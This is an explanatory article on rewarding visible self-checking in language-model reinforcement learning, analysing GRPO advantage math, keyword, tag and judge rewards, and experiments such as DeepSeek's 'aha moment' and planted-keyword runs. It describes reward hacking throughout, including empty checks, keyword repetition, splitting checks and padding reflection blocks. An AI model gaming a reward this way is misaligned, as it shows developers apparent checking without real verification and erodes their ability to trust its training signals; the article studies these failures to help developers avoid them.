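# Gaming of Rewards for Reflection Keywords and Verification Steps in Language Model Training

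## What is a reward for reflection, and why did developers add one?

A reward for reflection is an extra score that a language model receives during training when its written answer shows signs of self-checking. A program or another model looks for these signs in the text, such as the word "wait", the phrase "let me check", a passage between reflection tags, or a second derivation of the same result. Several teams built such scores from 2025 onwards, after reports that models which improved at mathematics also wrote more of this language. But a model can write the language without doing the checking, and a program that counts words gives the same score whether or not the model checked.

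### Training on correct answers

A language model first learns by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each complete response sampled from the model during training is called a rollout. In mathematics and programming, scoring can be done without people by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward.

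Much of the work on reflection rewards uses one training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it widely known with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a pair of reasoning models. For each question the model writes a group of rollouts, 16 of them in DeepSeek's case. Each rollout receives a reward r, and the algorithm turns that reward into an advantage:

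A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A rollout has a positive advantage if it scored above its group's average and a negative one if it scored below. Training raises the probability of the tokens (short pieces of text) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. To keep the model from changing too fast, training also limits how far one update can shift its probabilities and penalizes it for drifting away from a reference copy.

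Suppose the model writes four rollouts for a question, and only the first reaches the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. If two of the four were right, the advantages would be +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on variants of the algorithm, explains that this prevents division by zero in such cases.

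Standard GRPO computes one advantage for each rollout and applies it to every token, whether the token is part of the step that solved the problem or a stray "hmm". So if correct rollouts contain more checking language than incorrect ones, an outcome reward will make checking language more common, even though it doesn't reward that language directly.

### The "aha moment"

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without the usual first round of fine-tuning on worked examples. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Neither part rewarded reflection. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

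DeepSeek published a passage in which an intermediate version of the model stops halfway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words chosen by three experts: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

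The word counts are weaker evidence than that quotation makes them seem. "But" and "however" occur in any long argument, and the answers were getting longer, so raw counts would have risen even if the words had become no more frequent per page. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to when the use of "wait" rises sharply, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in length and accuracy to that change.

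*Inherited, Not Invented*, a later paper by Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that it usually comes from training data. The paper examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from models which did not use the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the 18 runs. In OLMo-3, whose makers released checkpoints from every stage, the word's frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, when the data included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it further, from 4.9 to 12.4.

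Reinforcement learning can also remove reflection words. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", until the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear once in about three million tokens. A second run with a much higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so pressure to keep answers short does not explain the loss. All these runs used models of at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a 671-billion-parameter model, and its run may have been different. Still, a rise in "wait" can no longer be taken as a general sign that a model has learned to reconsider.

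The word "wait" does carry some information, though. The same team gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose from 47.1% to 73.7% for openings with an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% for correct ones. The model received no reward for writing the word.

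### Four behaviours and a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, March 2025) made a more careful case for the value of checking. It examined why some models improve a great deal under reinforcement learning while others stall. The researchers trained two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for correct formatting. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

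The team then looked for four behaviours in the models' text:

- verification, or checking a result against what the problem asks for;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that has failed;
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller ones;
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the given numbers.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the counting. Qwen showed much more of all four before any reinforcement learning had taken place.

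Comparing two models proves little because they differ in many other ways, so the team modified Llama itself. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown games in prescribed styles, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples of one style before starting reinforcement learning. Five of the sets contained backtracking, alone or combined with other behaviours. Llama improved substantially after this priming, and with the right set it matched or exceeded Qwen. Two control sets contained none of these behaviours. One left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real examples. Llama stayed at roughly 30–35% with both, so the extra length evidently did not cause the improvement.

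The best-known result comes from another variant, in which every example showed the four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did as well after this priming as after priming on correct solutions. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the presence of the behaviours mattered more than the correctness of the examples. Because these results all came from one number game, they also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages that they had selected and rewritten to be rich in the behaviours. Llama again kept pace with Qwen, while a control version trained on pages where the behaviours were rare improved only slightly.

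### From a correlation to a payment

A developer might conclude from these findings that checking should be rewarded, since it is associated with improvement and seems to matter even when the answers are wrong. A reward term that searches for "let me check" takes only a few lines of code, while priming data takes work to prepare. The term also gives the algorithm a training signal when every rollout in a group is wrong and the outcome reward provides none.

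At least one developer has documented this reasoning. In *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) credits the "aha moment" as the inspiration for adding a reflection reward to GRPO, and bases the reward's design on the four behaviours described by Gandhi and colleagues. The total reward is a weighted sum of terms for accuracy, format and reflection. The trained model scored 73.8% on MATH-500, compared with 69.4% for a model trained without the reflection term. Wang calls this comparison an ablation, which is a test that removes one component and keeps everything else fixed. But the 69.4% comes from another team's run, so other differences between the two set-ups could account for the gap of 22 problems out of 500.

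The Countdown experiments do not directly support a reward for checking, because Gandhi and colleagues primed the starting model with the behaviours and rewarded only the answer. In the runs primed with all four behaviours, backtracking and verification increased, while subgoal setting and backward chaining, which did not help win games, declined. Rewarding the behaviours directly weakens this selection for what helps. The wrong-answer examples do not support such a reward either, because they still contained real attempts, tests and retreats. They are evidence that a model can learn to search from failed searches, but not that the wording of a search is enough.

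The correlation can also reverse when measured across single answers instead of whole training runs. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, measured what share of a model's reflection keywords appeared in correct answers. For one 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, the share was 26%, although 55.6% of its answers were correct. If both figures describe the same samples, wrong answers contained about three and a half times as many keywords on average as right ones. Harder problems probably cause both more reflection and more failures. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, found that verification predicted success and therefore rewarded it, but this increased verification without improving performance.

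### Five ways to compute the reward

Here, a reflection marker is any surface sign of checking that a program or judge can detect. A marker reward is an added term that rewards the presence, number or density of these markers. A rollout's total reward is the outcome reward plus the marker reward, and GRPO computes the advantage from this total. In the generic formulas below, n is the number of markers in the rollout, T is the rollout's length in tokens, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

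| Form | Marker reward |
|---|---|
| Presence | λ if n is at least 1, otherwise 0 |
| Count | λ × n |
| Density | λ × n / T |
| Required tags | λ if the rollout contains a correctly formed reflection block, otherwise 0 |
| Judge | λ × J, where J is a judge's score for the visible checking |

The presence form needs only a word list. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a study of self-reflection in language models, uses a typical one, classing a response as self-reflective if it contains any of 17 terms, such as "wait", "recheck" or "examine again". The study uses the list for measurement, but a developer could attach λ to it unchanged. "Wait" alone accounted for about 97.2% of the detections in DeepSeek-R1's output, so the 17-term test is close to a one-word test. A reward of this form ignores everything after the first match, and it ignores what the matched word means, so a response that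 mentions passengers who wait for a bus would earn it.

In the count form, each additional marker adds the same amount to the reward, up to the maximum answer length. Counts, too, were first used as a measurement. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025) tracks 15 words during training, including "yet" and "verify", on the grounds that their frequency "directly measures the model's reflective reasoning". It then adds ratios that relate the words to correct answers, because frequency alone is insufficient. A count does not capture what follows a word, or checking that uses none of the words. Late in their training run, Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen stop writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just try combinations until one worked. Qwen was still checking its attempts, but a count would have shown a decline.

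Reflection density is the number of reflection markers divided by the length of the answer, so a long answer gains nothing from length alone. *REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) computes it from the words "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". But a model can raise the density by adding markers or by leaving out the ordinary reasoning between them.

Tags remove the guesswork about which words count as reflection, since the model must mark the passage itself. *SRPO* (2025) gives a reward of 0.25 for correctly formatted reflection tags and has a separate term for the reflection's effect on the answer. Checking for tags shows only that a block exists, not what it contains. More elaborate formulas can have the same flaw. *Qwen Look Again* (2025), which deals with models that reason about images, uses the expression 1 − |L/N − ℓ| / ℓ, where N is the number of reflection blocks, L their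 total length and ℓ the ideal length of one block. The expression reaches its maximum of 1 when the average block has the ideal length, regardless of how many blocks there are or what they contain. The model's example data contained a single reflection per answer, but during training the model shifted to several short ones. The paper interprets this as the model avoiding overthinking, though the formula would have given the same score to filler blocks of the same length.

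A judge, usually a large language model, can assess what a reflection says, while a word list can only match keywords. Wang and colleagues, who reported the keyword shares above, have a judge score each rollout from 0 to 10 on five principles, which are whether the reflection is truthful, constructive, specific and substantive, and whether it adds information. They instruct the judge to penalise invented errors heavily. Such a judge has a fair chance of telling a recalculation from a repetition, but it sees only the text, so it cannot tell a sound check from a plausible one unless it can solve the problem. Judges also disagree about what counts as a revision. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, and by those labels the share of genuine revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. On the same sentences, one model judge found that the share fell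 from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second roughly agreed with the experts. The sample is small, but a reward based on the first judge would have moved in the wrong direction. DeepSeek kept learned judges out of R1-Zero's reward because it had found them open to exploitation in long training runs.

### A real check and an empty one

Take the question of how many whole numbers there are from 10 to 50, counting both ends. The answer is 41. One rollout might read:

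> 50 − 10 = 40, so there are 40 numbers. Wait, let me check with a smaller range. From 10 to 12 there are three numbers, while 12 − 10 is only 2. Subtraction leaves out one end, so the answer is 41.

And another:

> 50 − 10 = 40, so there are 40 numbers. Wait, let me check. There are 40 numbers, so this is correct. The answer is 40.

The first contains a real check, because the smaller range could have agreed with the subtraction but didn't. The second contains an empty check, which is text that looks like a check but tests nothing. Here it restates the answer and adds "this is correct", which would fit any answer.

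If the reward counts "wait" and "check", each rollout has two markers and receives 0.2 with λ at 0.1. A density reward favours the empty check, because its two markers sit in 26 words and signs instead of 43. The outcome reward separates the two rollouts here, 1 against 0. But if both had begun with the correct line, 50 − 10 + 1 = 41, the smaller range would have confirmed the answer, the empty check would have repeated it, and both rollouts would have received 1.2 in total, although only one did a real check.

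Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule, without getting better at what its developers wanted and sometimes while getting worse at it. This can happen because developers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they reward something measurable instead, and some bad outputs score as well on that measure as good ones.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed evaluator. DeepSeek observed reward hacking with a learned reward for helpfulness, which kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. With a marker reward, the corresponding failure is marker inflation, in which the model uses more reflection markers and earns a higher reward without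 catching correspondingly more errors.

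## How does a model learn to produce checking language without checking?

A small marker reward can cause marker inflation. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so when rollouts differ only in their markers, even a tiny bonus determines the whole update. This follows from the formula. The numbers below are calculated from invented rollouts, not measured in a training run.

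### When every answer in the group is right

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.05 for each reflection marker, and the model answers an easy question correctly four times, using 0, 1, 2 and 5 markers. The mean reward is 1.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.094.

| Markers (n) | Reward (1 + 0.05n) | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −1.07 |
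| 1 | 1.05 | −0.05 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | +0.15 | +1.60 |

The model would learn nothing from the outcome reward alone here. With the bonus, the rollout with five markers gets an advantage of +1.60, even though it is no more correct than the other three. That is nearly as much as the +1.73 that the only correct answer out of four got in the earlier example.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't help. Write λ for the weight, n̄ for the average number of markers in the group and s for their standard deviation. Then

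A = (λn − λn̄) / (λs) = (n − n̄) / s

and λ has dropped out. A bonus of 0.0005 per marker would give the same four advantages. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this result for a different bonus, based on the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. They also keep the small constant ε that programs add to the denominator. In the notation used here, their formula is

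A = (n − n̄) / (s + ε/λ)

Their program sets ε to 0.000001, so a developer would have to cut λ to about 0.0000005 to halve the advantages in the table.

Four wrong answers with the same marker counts would receive rewards of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, and their advantages would be the same as those of the four right answers. If the model cannot solve a question at all, training on such a group only teaches it to write more markers.

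The weight λ cancels fully only if nothing else in the reward varies within the group. If the reward also has a format term and one rollout breaks the format, both terms contribute to the standard deviation and λ matters again. Gwak and Ritter point out that how far the model moves depends on the limit on each update and the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, as well as on the advantages.

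*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026, not the Wang behind the reflection reward described earlier) reports measurements of this effect for a bonus unrelated to reflection. Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Whole groups often failed the task, which left the bonus as the main difference between attempts. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 in size, with no trend across the weights. (Advantages can get this large because Wang's program compared up to 200 single steps at a time, not four whole rollouts.) All three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less, although the collapsed models predicted their surroundings almost perfectly.

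### When some answers are right and some are wrong

Now suppose two of the four answers are right, with 0 and 1 markers, and two are wrong, with 2 and 5 markers. The rewards are 1.00, 1.05, 0.10 and 0.25. The advantages are about +0.93 and +1.05 for the right answers and −1.17 and −0.82 for the wrong ones. Without the bonus they would be +1 and −1, so correctness still has the larger effect. The weight matters here too, because at 0.005 per marker all four advantages lie within 0.02 of +1 or −1.

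In each pair, the bonus makes the rollout with more markers score higher. Only the length limit caps a count reward, so at a weight of 0.05, a wrong answer with 21 more markers than a right one would outscore it.

But as a whole, this group pushes the model away from markers, because the wrong answers contained most of them. A rough measure of the push is the sum of each rollout's advantage times its number of markers, which is −5.4 for the mixed group and +7.5 for the all-correct group. This sum ignores where the markers appear and how likely the model was to write them. Real mixed groups may often look like this one, since wrong answers can contain more reflection keywords than right ones, as the AIME figures suggested. If so, the outcome reward discourages markers as long as the model gets mixed results, and this effect weakens as mixed groups become rarer.

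### Why uniform groups become common

If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group are right or all are wrong is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

When a model solves a question half the time, the chance that all eight answers in a group are correct is under 1%. That chance rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, 66% at 95%, and 92% at 99%. Groups of 16 lower it to 19% at a success rate of 90%, but it is still 85% at 99%.

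*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts per problem. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would produce a uniform group on average. The share falls to 32% at a group size of 16 and 17% at 64. It can't fall below 11.2%, the share of problems that the model solved every time or never.

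These shares are for a model that isn't changing. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 problems, replacing the language model with one adjustable success probability per problem. The share of uniform groups rose towards one as the success rates climbed. In a log from an actual training run that used a method called DAPO, the share of problems with only correct answers also rose, but levelled off below one.

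When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from it under an outcome reward. With a marker reward, the same group trains marker use if its marker counts vary. GRPO scales the advantages in every group that varies at all to a standard deviation of about 1, so this group weighs as much as one split evenly between right and wrong answers. For a model with Llama's success rates and groups of eight, up to 44% of the Big-Math questions would train only marker use from the first step.

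### What changes without the division, or without the groups

Some versions of GRPO leave out the division and use the reward minus the group mean as the advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed one such version, Dr. GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The training library of Prime Intellect, a company that runs reinforcement learning for other developers, also subtracts only the group's baseline by default, according to the *Algorithms* page of its documentation.

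In the all-correct example, the advantages then shrink to −0.10, −0.05, 0 and +0.15, while those in the mixed group remain much larger, at +0.40, +0.45, −0.50 and −0.35. The same crude sum as before gives +0.7 for the all-correct group and −2.3 for the mixed group, so the mixed group's restraint outweighs the all-correct group's push. The bonus's weight also matters again, since a bonus ten times smaller gives a push ten times smaller in uniform groups.

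The direction of the push is still the same, though, and nothing opposes it in a uniform group. The push can also grow if counts rise. If the counts in the all-correct group went from 0, 1, 2 and 5 to 0, 20, 40 and 100, the advantages without the division would run from −2 to +3, which is more than a plain right-or-wrong reward can produce. With the division, the advantages would not change. Dropping the division therefore protects best while counts are low.

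Some evidence suggests that removing the division also helps with other small or noisy rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that answers were better and more varied without the division when a learned model supplied the reward, but that it made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. In Wang's household tasks, removing only the division raised the success rate from zero to the level of training without the bonus.

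DAPO instead discards any group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, then samples more to replace it. This would remove the marker-only updates, but only if the program checks correctness. A program could also be written to check whether all the rewards in a group are equal. With an outcome reward alone, both checks discard the same groups. With a marker bonus, four correct answers with different marker counts have different rewards, so the second check keeps them. A developer who adds the bonus could therefore disable the filter without noticing.

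Discarding uniform groups also leaves the smaller preference for markers inside mixed ones. Wang tried skipping only the groups in which every attempt failed, which rescued training in part and left a gap of 9.9 percentage points. (A correctness gate, which withholds the bonus from wrong answers, would silence the all-wrong groups but do nothing about the all-right ones.)

### Why the extra checks can be empty

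None of this yet explains why the model would write empty checks. It could earn the same bonus by actually checking its work, which would sometimes also make its answers more accurate.

Let the model's first answer be right with probability p. A real check repairs a wrong answer with probability c, and spoils a right one, through a mistake in the check itself, with probability b. If either kind of check contains one marker, the expected rewards are:

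- real check: p + (1 − p)c − pb + λ
- empty check: p + λ

The marker reward λ appears in both lines, so it does not favor the real check. Only the outcome reward can, and it does when (1 − p)c is larger than pb. If we assume c = 0.3 and b = 0.02, the real check adds 0.14 to the expected reward at a success rate of 50% but subtracts 0.004 at 95%. Above the break-even point of about 94%, the empty check earns slightly more reward and is also shorter. A model that has mastered most of its training problems therefore gains little from checking its answers on them, though skipping real checks could make it much less accurate on harder problems later.

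GRPO also cannot separate five empty checks from the sound calculation before them in the same rollout, since they all share one advantage and become more likely together. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call this kind of failure "feature-level exploitation", in which training amplifies surface traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

The easy ways for the model to do this depend on the form of the reward. The table follows from the definitions of the five forms, except for the last column, which is a guess about what a reasonably careful judge would do.

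| Cheap move | Presence | Count | Density | Required tags | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a keyword | First use only | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Restating the answer as confirmed | With a keyword | With a keyword | With a keyword | Inside the tags | Sometimes |
| Re-deriving an easy step | With a keyword | With a keyword | With a keyword | Inside the tags | Often |
| Splitting one check into several | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
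| Cutting other text | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Repeating keywords is the easiest form of gaming to block. Deng and colleagues count keywords that appear close together as one, so "wait, wait, wait" earns no more reward than "wait". But a "wait" at the start of every paragraph would still count each time.

A model that restates its answer may not need to add a separate keyword to earn a reflection reward. The word list in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes "'s correct" and "seems right" as signs of reflection. The paper uses the list to label reasoning steps, but if a reward were attached to it, "so 40, that's correct" would earn the reward by itself.

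Re-deriving an easy step is harder to rule out because it is a real calculation that could in principle have come out differently, but the model chooses a step it almost never gets wrong. Splitting one check into several is similar, since each piece may be sound. A check that tests three cases can become three checks with a "let me verify" before each, using some extra tokens.

Cutting other text works only on density. An answer with four markers in 400 tokens has a density of 0.01, and removing half of the text doubles it. Here the outcome reward resists, but only where the missing steps would have made the difference between a right and a wrong answer. (A reward for visible corrections invites yet another move, the deliberate first error.)

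### What keyword detectors get wrong

A word list also produces false alarms when no model is trying to exploit it, because words such as "but", "check" and "yet" appear in many sentences that have nothing to do with reflection. Liu and colleagues found so many false alarms for "wait" and "try again" that they left both off their list. Even this stricter list wrongly flagged a solution that said to increase k "and check again", although the model was only trying one value after another and wasn't reconsidering anything.

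Phrases can also mislead. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) looks for the paragraphs where a model accepts or rejects a step. It skips any paragraph containing "let me" or "let's" because sentences such as "let me check if this is correct" often announce a check without giving its result.

Keyword detectors also miss reflections, and these errors are just as common. *ReflCtrl* (2025) compared a four-term detector ("wait", "let me check", "double-check" and "alternatively") with a language model judge that marked where reflections began in 28,413 reasoning steps. The judge marked 64.8% of the steps that the detector flagged, and the detector found only 59.0% of the reflections that the judge marked. The detector missed "Hold on, is that right?" and checks with no trigger word.

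Many of the false alarms in that comparison were keywords repeated inside a reflection that had already begun. These double counts are harmless for someone studying reflections, but under a reward that counts keywords, each repeat would earn the bonus again.

The two methods still agreed on 87.3% of the steps, but a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the judge on 82.7%, because the judge marked only 17.3% of steps as the start of a reflection. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* reports agreement above 85% between its keyword list and several model judges, and that figure may need similar caution.

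Model judges also make errors. Liu and colleagues describe a solution that looks for the largest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500. It tries 496, finds that 3 doesn't divide it, and moves on to 492. GPT-4o-mini misclassified this as self-reflection. The researchers combined the judge with the keyword list so that each could filter out some of the other's mistakes.

Such errors make a measurement less accurate, and when the measurement is used as a reward, they also change what the model writes. A model that already writes "Hold on, is that right?" gets no bonus for it under the four-term list, but can get it by writing "Wait, is that right?" instead. The marker count then rises even though the model checks as often as before. Growth in the count may therefore reflect new checks, empty checks or a change of wording, which cannot be distinguished from the count alone.

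### Experiments with a planted keyword

How quickly does a model find a rewarded word that nobody has told it about? Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this with arbitrary words, mostly "silver", not with reflection words. The model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, had to write short texts that met checkable conditions, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and only lowercase letters. The training reward combined a visible part for meeting the conditions with a hidden part for containing the word:

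reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

Here w is the weight of the hidden part. The prompt contained no request for the word. Each run lasted 100 steps and could cost as little as $0.64.

One set of runs dropped the conditions, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and varied the rewarded word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of them did |
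|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" appeared in about one story in 625, so with 128 stories per step the model would at first have produced it roughly once every five steps. That was enough for the word to start becoming more frequent. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits take longer to learn but can still be learned. However, the evidence covers only six words, all of which appeared in the model's stories before training, so it doesn't rule out a frequency below which an exploit would not be learned.

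The difficulty of the visible task also mattered. In these runs, the hidden word and the prompts stayed the same, but the number of active conditions and how they were scored changed.

| Visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every condition at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
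| Meet any one condition | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible reward because the task was either too hard or already mastered. This fits the derivation for uniform groups, where the model can learn only from the bonus. The table seems to give one run per row, so the gap between 47 and 58 steps may be noise, but the gap between 38 and 77 is less likely to be.

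Two attempts to discourage the word "silver" backfired. In one, Prime Intellect added a condition that banned the letter "v". This made the visible task harder, the visible reward levelled off, and the model turned to the hidden reward instead. In the other, a system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Use of the word rose sharply from step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. The difference was smaller in a 3-billion-parameter model, where the rise came at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely. Permission to "optimize for any scoring patterns" had no consistent effect. With it, use of the word rose sharply from step 51 in the smaller model, but did not take off within 100 steps in the larger one.

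The hidden reward varied most within groups when 34% to 58% of the texts contained "silver", within two steps of when the word's use rose sharply. The variation then fell to almost nothing, as expected of a yes-or-no bonus once nearly every text earns it. A reward for the presence of "wait" should stop varying in the same way. A reward for the number of times it appears can keep varying, because even when every rollout contains the word, some will contain it five times and others eight. Wang's results suggest that this continued variation is a danger sign, since the prediction bonus kept varying within groups in the runs that collapsed, while another signal that reached its maximum everywhere did not cause a collapse.

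These experiments do not test whether the weight of the bonus cancels. Prime Intellect doesn't state which advantage formula the runs used, and its documentation from about the same time, *bring your own algorithms*, gives the version without the division as the default. Also, unlike "wait", which sometimes comes before a real correction, "silver" could never help with the task. Some models, including OLMo-3, already write "wait" often before reinforcement learning begins, so their rollouts would contain different counts for a reward to act on from the first step, without the long search that delayed "Tuesday".

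## What happened in training runs that rewarded checking?

Rewarding visible checks usually produces more of them. Few teams have trained the same model both with and without the reward, so it is harder to tell whether it also improves the answers. One of the clearest comparisons comes from agents that carry out tasks using terminal commands.

### A bonus for verifying in the terminal

Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 78,000 example sessions, then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps on about 3,500 terminal tasks. The model attempted each task eight times and received a reward of 1 only if its work passed every test.

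To decide which behaviours to reward, the team took a model trained on the outcome reward alone and measured how well 12 features of its sessions predicted success. The two best predictors were verifying before finishing, which was associated with success (0.632), and repeating earlier commands, which was associated with failure (0.631), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. For a yes-or-no feature like verification, 0.632 means it was about 26 percentage points more common in successful sessions than in failed ones.

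The team then ran GRPO with a bonus for verification turns and, separately, with a penalty for repetitive turns. Both changed the behaviour they targeted. The penalty noticeably improved the average score on four benchmarks, but the verification bonus gave no improvement over the outcome reward alone. The final model, trained with the penalty, averaged 19.4 points out of 100, up from 12.5 before reinforcement learning.

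Yao and colleagues conclude that verification goes along with success without directly causing it. That conclusion may be too broad, given how they measured verification. They counted a session as verified if at least one of the last three commands before finishing only read something, such as listing a directory or printing a file. If the bonus used the same rule, an agent could earn it by listing a directory and ignoring the result. The experiment is good evidence against rewarding such a shallow sign of verification, but it doesn't show that thorough testing would be useless. The final model's average also varied by about a point between seeds, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

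The run was also only a mild test of marker inflation, because the penalty was small. It was 0.05 per token, capped at 0.15 per rollout, while advantages from the outcome reward are typically around 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the weight of a term inside the reward, but Yao and colleagues added their bonus or penalty to the advantage after that step, so its weight did not cancel.

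The penalty applied when a command and its output both closely resembled those of an earlier turn, so an agent that repeated a check and got the same result would trigger it. The penalty helped, and it discourages one kind of empty check that the other term, which didn't help, could have rewarded.

### Several short reflections instead of one

*Qwen Look Again* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with rewards for accuracy, format, and a balance between the number of reflections and their length. The balance term, 1 − |L/N − ℓ| / ℓ, is highest when the average length of a reflection, L/N, equals an ideal length ℓ, set to 100 tokens. The model first learned the format from 2,000 examples. During reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems, it went from one reflection per answer to several, while the total length of its reflections fell. Some of the extra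 reflections were empty, with a closing tag right after the opening one.

The formula can reward all of these changes. Suppose the model starts with one reflection of 180 tokens:

| Reflections in the answer | Average length | Balance reward |
|---|---|---|
| One of 180 tokens | 180 | 0.20 |
| The same text split into two blocks | 90 | 0.90 |
| One of 180 tokens plus an empty block | 90 | 0.90 |
| One cut to 100 tokens | 100 | 1.00 |
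| Two of 50 tokens | 50 | 0.50 |

As long as reflections average well above 100 tokens, the model can raise its reward by splitting a reflection, adding an empty block or cutting text. Once the average is below 100, each of these lowers the reward.

Even if the model split its checks, it must also have cut something, because splitting alone would have left the total length unchanged. It may have cut padding, as the paper's remarks about avoiding overthinking suggest, but the formula would have rewarded cutting the useful part of a check just as much.

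One published example doesn't look like gaming. When asked whether a picture contains both zebras and tigers, the model writes an empty reflection early on and a 63-word one after its reasoning. The 63-word reflection is already under 100 tokens, so adding an empty one would have lowered the average length and, with it, the balance reward. The paper suggests that the model was looking at the image again without needing to write anything down.

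A later experiment in the same paper casts some doubt on this. The developers built a version that copies the image's tokens into the answer at the start of each reflection, which scored 60.3% on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. When they cut off the written part of every reflection, the score fell to 56.1%, below the original model's 58.6%. Cutting a reflection short differs from a model leaving it empty on its own, but the result suggests that the text contributed to the score.

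Without the copied image tokens, the trained model scored 58.8% on MMMU and 64.2% on MMStar, another set of image questions, compared with 58.6% and 63.9% for the original. These small gains come from the whole training recipe. The paper's ablation removes the entire reinforcement learning stage, not the balance term alone, so it cannot show whether rewarding balanced reflections helped.

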